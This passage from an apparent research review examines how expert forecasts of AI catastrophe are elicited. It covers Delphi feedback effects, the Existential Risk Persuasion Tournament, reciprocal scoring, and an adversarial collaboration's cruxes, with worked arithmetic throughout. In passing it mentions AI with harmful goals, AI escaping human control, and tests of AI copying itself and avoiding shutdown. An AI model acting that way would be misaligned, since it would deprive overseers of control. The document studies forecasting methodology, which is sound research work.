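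Panellists disagreed widely about misalignment in their written comments. One considered catastrophe quite likely under business as usual because by 2030 AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and their developers might not notice that the systems had harmful goals. Another doubted that current AI tools could form their own goals, so an average of the two views would not represent either panellist.

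Saeri and colleagues warn that their panellists have no track record of accurate forecasting and may overestimate extreme outcomes. They say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, citing a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a loose test, because estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing, and the panel and Metaculus used different thresholds for harm. Forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. Neither comparison shows whether the panel's estimates are too high.

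### What changed between rounds

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, but neither the paper nor its supplement compares the first with the last, so the published results cannot show whether the sharp disagreement about catastrophe grew, shrank or stayed the same. They also cannot show whether the most worried or the least worried experts changed their estimates more. The supplement's example of feedback on severity comes only from the third round, whereas its example for vulnerability covers the second and third. Panellists may therefore have had only one chance to revise their severity estimates after seeing everyone else's.

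The supplement includes comments from individuals who changed their minds. After reading others' reasons, one expert raised the education sector from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to failures involving several AI systems, because schools now use AI for tutoring, grading and supervising exams. Another expert refused to change his ratings, arguing that every type of actor was at least highly vulnerable to false information, since even AI developers depend on software and guidance that it can corrupt.

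These comments show that some panellists responded to arguments and at least one dissenter did not change their mind, but not how common either response was, because the researchers picked three to five excerpts per risk for being clear, concrete, distinctive and representative. A table of first-round and third-round answers from the 214 people who finished would be much more informative. The researchers' data is online, so anyone could make this table if the files keep the rounds separate.

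## How feedback changes answers: learning, anchoring and conformity

Some panellists in the study by Saeri and colleagues changed their ratings after reading others' reasons. Since the 1950s, researchers have run experiments on why people revise their answers and whether the revised answers are better. Most of these experiments involved students or members of the public and covered subjects other than AI.

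### Three reasons to revise

Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. She then reads an anonymous colleague's account of how criminals might steal a powerful model and strip out its safeguards. If she had not considered this, she has a reason to raise her estimate even if everyone else on the panel said 1%.

She might also learn from the numbers alone. If most of the panel said 10%, they may know something she doesn't. How far she should move depends on how much the others know and whether they reached their answers independently. If all five members of a panel are equally well informed and worked independently, she should give her own answer a fifth of the weight. If the other four all took their answer from the same report, they count as one source, and she should give her own answer about half the weight.

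An expert may also move her answer toward the group's because she dislikes standing alone or wants to avoid explaining an outlying answer. Psychologists call this normative influence, as distinct from informational influence, in which people move because they think the others are probably right.

| Reason to revise | Direction | Who moves most | If she learns that the others were guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
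| New argument | Wherever the argument points, even away from the median | People who had not thought of it | She keeps her new answer |
| Inference from others' knowledge | Towards the panel's answer | People who know least | She goes back |
| Social pressure | Towards the majority | People who mind being alone | She may stay with the majority |

Medians and quartiles cannot distinguish these reasons, but individual answers can help. If several people move away from the median after reading the comments, an argument is the most likely cause, because the other two reasons would move them toward the median.

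People also revise their answers without feedback, because they have had time to think or have noticed a mistake. A good experiment therefore includes a group that answers twice and gets no feedback in between.

### How a panel can converge without evidence

A simple model shows what feedback can do when nobody learns anything:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × panel median

The weight *w* ranges from 0, for someone who ignores the panel, to 1, for someone who adopts its median. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%, and each uses a weight of 0.3. The expert at 40% moves to 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 3 = 28.9%. The table shows the panel's estimates through two revisions.

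| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 40% | 3% | 10.2% | 39 points |
| After one revision | 1.6% | 2.3% | 3% | 4.4% | 28.9% | 3% | 8.04% | 27.3 points |
| After two revisions | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3% | 4.0% | 21.1% | 3% | 6.5% | 19.1 points |

The median stays the same, but the mean falls by more than a third and the range halves, even though no one receives any evidence about AI. Nearly all of the fall in the mean comes from the fifth expert. If that expert ignored the feedback and the others responded as before, the mean after one revision would be 10.26%, almost unchanged.

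The effect of feedback also depends on which statistic the facilitator shows. If the panel sees its mean of 10.2% instead of its median, and each expert moves 30% of the way towards it, the mean stays at 10.2% and the median rises from 3% to about 5.2%. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found that estimates of AI risk are skewed in the same way, with the mean above the median. Showing respondents the median would lower the estimates of the most worried, and using the mean instead would raise most of the others.

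The model assumes that people move a fixed share of the distance in percentage points. With small probabilities, they may instead think in ratios, so that 1% and 3% seem as far apart as 3% and 9%. Applying the same weight to the logarithms of the estimates brings the expert at 40% down to about 18% in one revision, and the mean to 5.9%. If people think this way, high estimates fall even further than they do in the percentage-point model.

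### Feedback that was false

Researchers can test whether seeing numbers alone changes people's answers by showing them false ones. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant did this in a Delphi study, published in 1971, on goals for the University of Virginia's school of education. They told participants that a goal the group had rated low had scored high. In the next round, participants rated it above average.

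Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer described a more detailed test in Linstone and Turoff's collection *The Delphi Method* (1975). Over four rounds, a class of transport planners (the published averages are consistent with 21 people) rated nine goals for an imaginary road or rail scheme on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the researchers altered the chart for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs down to show a very different average. They chose this goal because the class seemed to agree about it, and they gave no written comments with the chart.

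In the second round, several participants moved towards the false average. They then saw the true results of that round, and most of the shift had disappeared by the third. Scheibe and colleagues thought participants had returned to their first answers because the group now seemed closer to them. The small permanent shift that the researchers also reported is unconvincing, because the average for the altered goal ended about 0.3 points below where it began, and the averages for three unaltered goals moved further.

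False feedback alone cannot show whether people changed their answers because they learned from it or because they felt pressure to conform, since anyone who believes the numbers has good reason to treat them as evidence. The topic points slightly towards pressure, because how much cost should matter is largely a question of values, so participants had less to learn from classmates' ratings than they would from classmates' estimates of a fact. A questionnaire after the study also points towards pressure. Participants who had moved closest to the most common answer were less satisfied with the process and found it harder to exchange ideas through the feedback. One would expect the opposite if they had moved because they had learned something.

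Personality affects these revisions. In the same collection, Norman Mulgrave and Alex Ducanis reported a three-round Delphi with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers. The students estimated facts, answered questions about schools, and judged which values Americans would and should hold. In both later rounds, the most dogmatic students changed significantly more answers than the least dogmatic, although Mulgrave and Ducanis had predicted that they would change the fewest. The researchers suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority, and that these students treated the group median as one because they had no other. There is no recognised authority on the chance of an AI catastrophe either, so panellists might treat their group's median the same way.

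### Majorities without names

Anonymity hides each panellist's status but not the number of people on each side, which can also sway answers. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people matched the lengths of lines after actors in the room had all given the same obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. They conformed much less often when they could write their answers privately, so the privacy of a Delphi questionnaire should reduce conformity but not eliminate it.

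In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that some pressure towards consensus remains in Delphi panels. They warned that panellists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise. An expert who writes "this is certain to happen" might therefore sway an anonymous panel for the same reasons that a confident speaker sways a meeting.

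A majority sometimes has little effect on people's answers. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people recruited online ten yes-or-no questions about future events, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Participants gave an answer, a reason and a confidence rating. They then saw the answers and reasons of 6 to 18 other people, two-thirds of whom had given the opposite answer. Participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten.

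Those changes did not make the group more accurate overall, because about as many people switched to the wrong answer as to the right one. Everyone faced a majority that disagreed with them, whether they had started out right or wrong, so the number of people on each side did not indicate which answer was right. Participants could improve only by recognising the better reasons, and they did not do so reliably. On one question, persuasive arguments led many more people to the wrong answer than to the right one.

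The yes-or-no format probably hides some influence. Someone who goes from 90% to 60% confidence in "yes" has become much less sure but still counts as unchanged. Bolger and colleagues note that people change their answers far more in real Delphi studies, which usually let them make partial changes on a scale.

Confidence did not predict who changed their answers in this experiment. But in an earlier study of people forecasting Australian rules football, *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011), forecasters who were less confident than the others were more likely to revise. This tendency helps the panel only if the less confident forecasters are also less accurate, but it makes the panel worse when an unsure forecaster is right and a confident one is wrong.

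### Staying with one's own first answer

The reluctance to change in the 2023 experiment is common in research on advice. People tend to give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, even when they have no reason to think they are better informed. In the model, this means *w* is small. One reason is that people know the grounds for their own view and can only guess at other people's. Another is that they anchor on their earlier number.

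Researchers have trouble separating these causes because the usual procedure shows people their old answers. Mulgrave and Ducanis reminded students of their previous estimates, and so did Bolger and colleagues. The 272-expert study went further and filled in the earlier answers on the form, so keeping them took no effort. Organisers could measure the effect of pre-filling by giving a random half of the panel a blank form, with their old answers on a separate page. If that half revises much more, the pre-filled answers were discouraging the others from revising.

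This kind of anchoring can protect a minority view, because an expert who answered 40% keeps her answer instead of moving toward the group. It also preserves mistakes, since a panellist who misread a question's deadline in the first round may repeat the error in every later round.

### Showing statistics or showing reasons

Most laboratory studies of Delphi have given participants only a mean or median as feedback, so their results may understate how well the method works when run carefully. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviews the experiments and recommends giving the average together with reasons from everyone. Asking only outliers for reasons can miss differences in reasoning between people who gave the same forecast.

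The recommendation draws on Rowe and Wright's own experiment (1996), which compared three groups of forecasters. One saw means and medians, one saw other people's reasons without any averages, and the third answered again without feedback. The people who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to make them more accurate, and their group improved most. People in the other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy.

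Rowe and Wright concluded that people change their forecasts more in response to social pressure than to information, but that information leads to better changes. The results fit the claim about better changes well. The claim about social pressure is doubtful, because the group without feedback had no majority to conform to, yet it also made larger changes than the group given reasons. Some of the changes in the statistics group probably also came from people second-guessing themselves. Reading a colleague's reasons may also have made people think harder before abandoning a forecast.

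Good information can lead people to change more answers. At RAND, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, asked two groups 20 general knowledge questions. Telling people where their own answers stood in the group's distribution was no better than giving them the median and quartiles. When the researchers added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, people changed more answers and accuracy improved significantly.

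The difference may come from the quality of what people read. The RAND researchers chose facts they knew were relevant, while a panellist's reason for a forecast may be weak or wrong. Comments in a Delphi study of AI are more like panellists' reasons than like the RAND facts. A facilitator could check facts in the comments before passing them on, for example by confirming that a cited incident took place, but cannot check whether an argument about 2050 is right.

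### Does feedback make a group more accurate?

In the studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed, Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in one. They also beat the average answer of people who never interacted in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. This is the best general evidence that Delphi works, but counting wins ignores the size of each difference, and Rowe and Wright describe the advantage over simple averaging as only moderate.

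Delphi panels' advantage over people who never interact is also weaker evidence for feedback than it looks. The panels answer several times and the others usually answer once, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again. Two experiments in the 1980s, one by David Boje and Keith Murnighan and the other by Frederick Parenté and colleagues, included groups that re-estimated without feedback. According to Rowe and Wright, feedback added nothing or did harm in such comparisons, but it usually consisted of little more than an average.

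Feedback seems to help most when the panel has knowledge to share. In 1971, Marvin Jolson and Gerald Rossow ran separate panels of computing company staff and naval personnel. A panel's estimates became more accurate over the rounds when the facts came from its own field, and less accurate when they didn't. People who know nothing about the diameter of Jupiter may sensibly move towards the group's median, but this doesn't help if the others are guessing too.

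Agreement can also keep growing after accuracy stops improving. In most of the RAND experiments that Dalkey (1968) described in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, the spread of answers shrank with every round. But Klaus Brockhoff, in a study that Rowe and Wright cite, found that accuracy improved until the third round and then declined. Another study found that accuracy improved until the fourth round but not afterwards.

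### When influence narrows a group and when it corrects one

Two well-known experiments outside the Delphi tradition seem to have opposite results. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in a year. The students worked in groups of 12, estimated each quantity five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's answers, depending on the question.

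When the students saw one another's answers, the spread of their answers narrowed and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not clearly improve. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so a government using that range to judge what was plausible would have been more likely to miss the truth than before.

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) recruited more than 1,300 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal. In decentralised networks of 40 people, everyone had the same number of connections and saw the average answer of the few people they were connected to. The spread of answers fell in these networks too, but the mean became more accurate. In centralised networks, where one person was connected to everybody, the group's answers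 moved towards that person's, which could bring the mean closer to the truth or take it further away.

The decentralised groups improved because people with better first estimates revised them less. In an invented example, five people guess the number of sweets in a jar that holds 500. Their guesses are 200, 300, 350, 450 and 500, with a mean of 360.

| Who moves halfway to the mean | New guesses | New mean | Error of the mean |
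|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200, 300, 350, 450, 500 | 360 | 140 |
| Everyone | 280, 330, 355, 405, 430 | 360 | 140 |
| Only the three least accurate | 280, 330, 355, 450, 500 | 383 | 117 |
| Only the three most accurate | 200, 300, 355, 405, 430 | 338 | 162 |

If everyone is equally open to influence, the error in the group's mean doesn't change. The mean becomes more accurate if the best guessers are the least open to influence, and less accurate if the worst guessers are.

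Group members' guesses can become more accurate on average even when the group's mean does not improve. The average of their squared errors equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of their guesses (the average squared distance from the mean). When everyone moves halfway to the mean, the variance falls from 11,400 to 2,850 and the average squared error falls from 31,000 to 22,450, but the mean is still wrong by 140 sweets. A panellist could therefore truthfully report that feedback had brought her closer to the answer even though the panel's mean was no more accurate.

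The shape of the network does not fully explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve, because when each student saw the average of all 12, everyone had equal influence, much as in Becker's decentralised networks. Differences in measurement probably matter more. A few enormous guesses made the students' answers extremely skewed, so Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups on a logarithmic scale, while Becker and colleagues used the ordinary mean. A change can bring the ordinary mean closer to the truth without improving the group's result on a logarithmic scale. The Zurich experiment was also much smaller, which made a modest improvement harder to detect. Finally, people may be better at telling whether they can judge a plate of food than whether they know the Swiss murder rate.

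In both experiments, influence narrowed the spread of a group's answers. The results differ on whether the people who resist influence are better informed, which probably depends on the topic. Early Delphi experiments at RAND had already suggested that accuracy matters, since how far people moved their answers depended on how far they were from the true answer as well as from the median.

### From sweets and students to AI experts

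Nearly all these participants were students or people recruited online, and most of the questions had answers that were already known or would be within months. Rowe and Wright expect real experts to resist feedback more than students do, unless they can see its value. An AI researcher who has published her view of catastrophic risk has thought about it for longer than a student has thought about the Swiss crime figures he is asked to estimate, and she has more to lose by changing her mind. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not bring its two camps together, which fits this expectation. AI experts may therefore move less towards a median than the participants in these experiments did.

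These studies are less useful for judging whether such movement improves a forecast. In Becker's experiment, the researchers could check that the people who held firm were more accurate. Nobody can check this for forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050. An expert may refuse to come down from 40% because she has studied the problem closely, or because she has built a career on warning about it. Another may refuse to go up from 0.1% because he knows what present systems can't do, or because he finds the subject embarrassing. Feedback will improve the group's forecast if the people who resist it are better informed, but worsen it if they are merely more committed to their views.

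AI panels also resemble a centralised network in that a widely quoted figure, such as the 5% median from AI Impacts, can influence everyone before the first round, even if the facilitator never shows it. Panellists who later see that their colleagues also said 5% may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

Researchers could learn more by running these experiments on AI experts. They could randomly assign panellists to see the median, the written reasons, both, or only their own earlier answers. Alongside the questions about catastrophe, the panel could forecast AI developments whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as a test score or a company's spending on computing. Researchers could then check whether the experts who revised these short-term forecasts least had been the most accurate. If so, that would be some reason to trust the same experts when they resist revising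 their longer-term forecasts, though someone good at predicting next year's test scores may have no special insight into whether AI will escape human control.

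## Tournaments and debates between experts who disagree

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid participants for being right and for changing each other's minds. Delphi studies usually pay for neither. In 2023, the institute ran a smaller project in which people with opposing views of AI spent two months working out why they disagreed. Few participants in either project changed their views much, and both projects ended before most of the recent progress in AI.

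### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, disease, nuclear weapons and other causes. The group consisted of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote one of the organisers' accounts. Only some of the experts specialised in AI. They included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think tank staff who study existential risk in general.

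Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts once more.

Organisers can reward accuracy on near-term questions with a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between her probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose she believes an event has a 10% chance. If she reports 10%, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. It rises to 0.098 if she reports 1% and to 0.13 if she reports 30%. Her expected penalty is lowest when she reports what she believes, but this incentive is very weak for tiny probabilities. Someone who believes 0.1% and reports 1% adds only 0.00008 to her expected penalty,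 though the difference matters a good deal when the event is human extinction.

For forecasts beyond 2030, the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers. They also paid bonuses to people who did this well and wrote persuasive explanations.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. The table shows median probabilities by 2100. The figures for AI come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and those for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts in the AI rows are AI specialists, while those in the other rows come from every field.

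| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two groups' medians for AI differ by a factor of 5.6 for catastrophe and 7.9 for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the two medians in each group may come from different people. But they suggest that the groups had fairly similar views of how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone, and disagreed mainly about how likely a catastrophe was.

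Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave forecasts on the assumption that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. These ratios are unreliable because fewer than 25 AI experts answered and the survey defined extinction slightly differently from the tournament.

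Few people changed their minds during the tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and this was true even of the most active participants.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*) argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and long-run outcomes have few good proxies. Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to get around these problems. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021, *Reciprocal Scoring*) proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. If a forecaster expects the other team to research the question carefully and answer well, her best strategy is to do the same.

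The method has an obvious weakness: it rewards forecasters as much for agreeing on a careless answer as for agreeing on a careful one. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these answers, none of them has a reason to switch, because anyone who does loses the prize.

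The lazy answers are no longer stable if Anna always works hard and the others know that someone will. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working hard too, provided everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. That assumption is reasonable for many questions but very doubtful for AI risk, where careful people reach answers that differ a hundredfold.

The scoring also gives a forecaster a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks, such as an important article in a language that few of them understand. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, to move the median, the person who finds it must also persuade many teammates that it matters, and an unusual argument may not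 persuade them.

Under pure reciprocal scoring, an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% but expects the other team's median to be 2% should submit 2%. The method's inventors reply that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect bias from one another. That reply is weaker for AI risk than for next year's inflation, because each camp in the AI debate doubts the other's judgement.

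Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group that had no incentive for accuracy. Measuring accuracy required questions with known answers, so the experiment can't show that reciprocal scoring works for events decades away.

The persuasion tournament reduced the pressure to give a conventional answer by asking participants for their own forecast and, separately, for a prediction of what experts and superforecasters would say. An expert who believed the probability was 20% but expected others to say 2% could report both numbers without losing money. But nothing then rewarded her for getting her own forecast right, except insofar as the work also helped her predict other people's forecasts.

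Conventional answers can also regain their advantage when analysts interpret the results. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The best-scoring fifth of the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the AI experts as a whole. If people who predict others well also predict events well, this is a reason to trust the lower figures. However, the superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

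### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if participants with limited time and attention looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would not face the embarrassment of being proved wrong.

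They offer two observations in support. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. Both observations fit the explanation, but both could have other causes. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans will make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without any bias. People who work mostly with worried colleagues would overestimate how common worry is. The observations also concern only the worried participants, although superforecasters can look for confirming evidence too.

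Critics of the tournament thought the participants hadn't debated properly. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months divided among many questions was too little time to absorb those arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues quoted one worried participant who admitted that he had come unprepared to explain why he thought people underrated AI, because he had half forgotten that intelligent people disagreed.

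Participants who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described slow comment threads between mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled waiting over a week for feedback and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. A commenter reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people meant to persuade others were absent from the later discussions.

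The selection of participants may also have widened the gap before discussion began. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. This suggests that people differ in how dangerous they think the world is in general, and arguments about AI alone would be unlikely to change that.

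### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute next tested the complaint about poor debate through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 participants.

The organisers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and argued their case well. The other 11 participants were "concerned" experts, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of these experts. Because the organisers selected people for their opposed views, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided AI experts are in general.

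The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This definition is much stricter than the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, which required only the death of a tenth of humanity.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The callers had to summarise each other's position before looking for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when an exchange became combative.

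| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, and nearly all of the movement came from the concerned side. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said the reason was the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to discuss regulation. Some of this small convergence therefore probably had nothing to do with the other side's arguments, but the project had no comparison group that read the same news without debating, so it couldn't measure how much.

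The sceptics also disagreed among themselves, with initial estimates ranging from one in a billion to 3%. By the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned group, 2.4%, was close to the highest among the sceptics, 2%. The median of all 22 final answers is therefore 2.2%, though few participants gave an estimate near it.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible reasons for the disagreement. One was that the groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, since participants had each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project and could summarise the opposing arguments well. The evidence is stronger for the sceptics, who spent more than twice as long on the project as the other group, did set reading on the case for worry, and could attend question sessions with AI risk experts.

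The sceptics may also have missed part of the concerned group's position. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's first argument was that humanity survives only if many things go right. The sceptics left this out when they summarised the group's position.

Different expectations about the next few years did not explain most of the groups' disagreement about the risk. In their answers about cruxes, the groups still mostly disagreed about the risk when they assumed the same developments by 2030.

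The groups differed far more about the long run. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups also differed about how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

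The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The median probability that at least one would happen was 30% among sceptics and 40% among concerned participants. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly. Spreading 30% evenly over a thousand years would put about 2.3 percentage points before 2100.

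This question changed both the period and the outcomes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the agreement. An intermediate question suggests that widening the outcomes alone isn't enough to produce agreement. When participants forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%. The longer period probably accounts for most of the agreement. But it is hard to forecast that far ahead, and a figure such as 30% for a millennium may mean little more than that the forecaster thinks almost anything could happen.

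The last explanation was that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to predict the future.

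### How much an answer is worth

To find out what would change people's minds, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them, spending about ten minutes on each. The organisers developed the most promising of these into four more rigorous questions, on which participants spent about an hour each. For every crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did.

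Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by value of information, which they define as how much knowing the answer would change a person's belief, in expectation. An example shows how this works. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 30% chance that, by 2030, testers will find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if they do, her estimate will rise to 35%. Her other answers fix what she must believe if they don't:

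(20% − 30% × 35%) / 70% = 9.5 / 70 = 13.6%

She has a 30% chance of moving up by 15 points and a 70% chance of moving down by 6.4 points. Weighted by their probabilities, these moves cancel out, because anyone who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried. So a useful measure must count the size of the changes in both directions.

Information theory supplies one in the form of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a probability *p* it is

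H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when a forecaster is certain and 1 when she thinks an event is as likely as not. At a forecast of 20%, it is 0.722. After the crux resolves, it will be 0.934 if she has moved to 35% and 0.573 if she has moved to 13.6%, so her expected entropy is 0.681. The crux therefore removes 0.041, or 5.6%, of her initial entropy. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it, so the crux provides 5.6% of the maximum possible information.

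The two examples that Rosenberg and colleagues publish fit this measure. In one, a concerned participant whose forecast is 25% considers a crux with a 20% chance of happening. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. In the other, a sceptic's forecast of 1% would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Measured by entropy, the two questions are worth 5.2% and 9.3% of an oracle's answer, in line with their report's statement that at least half of each group had a question worth at least 5–10%. A measure based on squared changes in probability would give 4.7% for the first and only 1.4% for the second, because the sceptic's forecast moves by so few percentage points.

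A dramatic event can have less value than a mundane one because it is less likely to happen. Suppose the expert at 20% would move to 90% after a shocking incident but gives that incident only a 1% chance. Its value is about 2.3% of the maximum, less than half that of the test result. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and kept them separate from cruxes.

The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about AI alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics generally wanted to see dangers happen before they would believe theories about them. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although they take up a lot of public debate. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their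 minds. As with feedback in a Delphi study, this could reflect social pressure or trust in what colleagues know.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how far each crux would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant, because a question that would change one person's mind may not bring two people closer together. One of the best cruxes by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 in expectation, or by roughly 5%.

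Some arithmetic shows why a large number was unlikely, so a small one is not necessarily a failure. If the expert at 20% is paired with a sceptic at 1% who also gives the test result a 30% chance, the gap between them is 19 points. The sceptic would go to 2.4% if the result happens and 0.4% if it doesn't. The gap would grow to 32.6 points with the result and fall to 13.2 without it, and the average of those, weighted by 30% and 70%, is again 19. When two people agree about how likely a crux is, and the same person stays more worried either way, the expected gap in percentage points equals the current gap.

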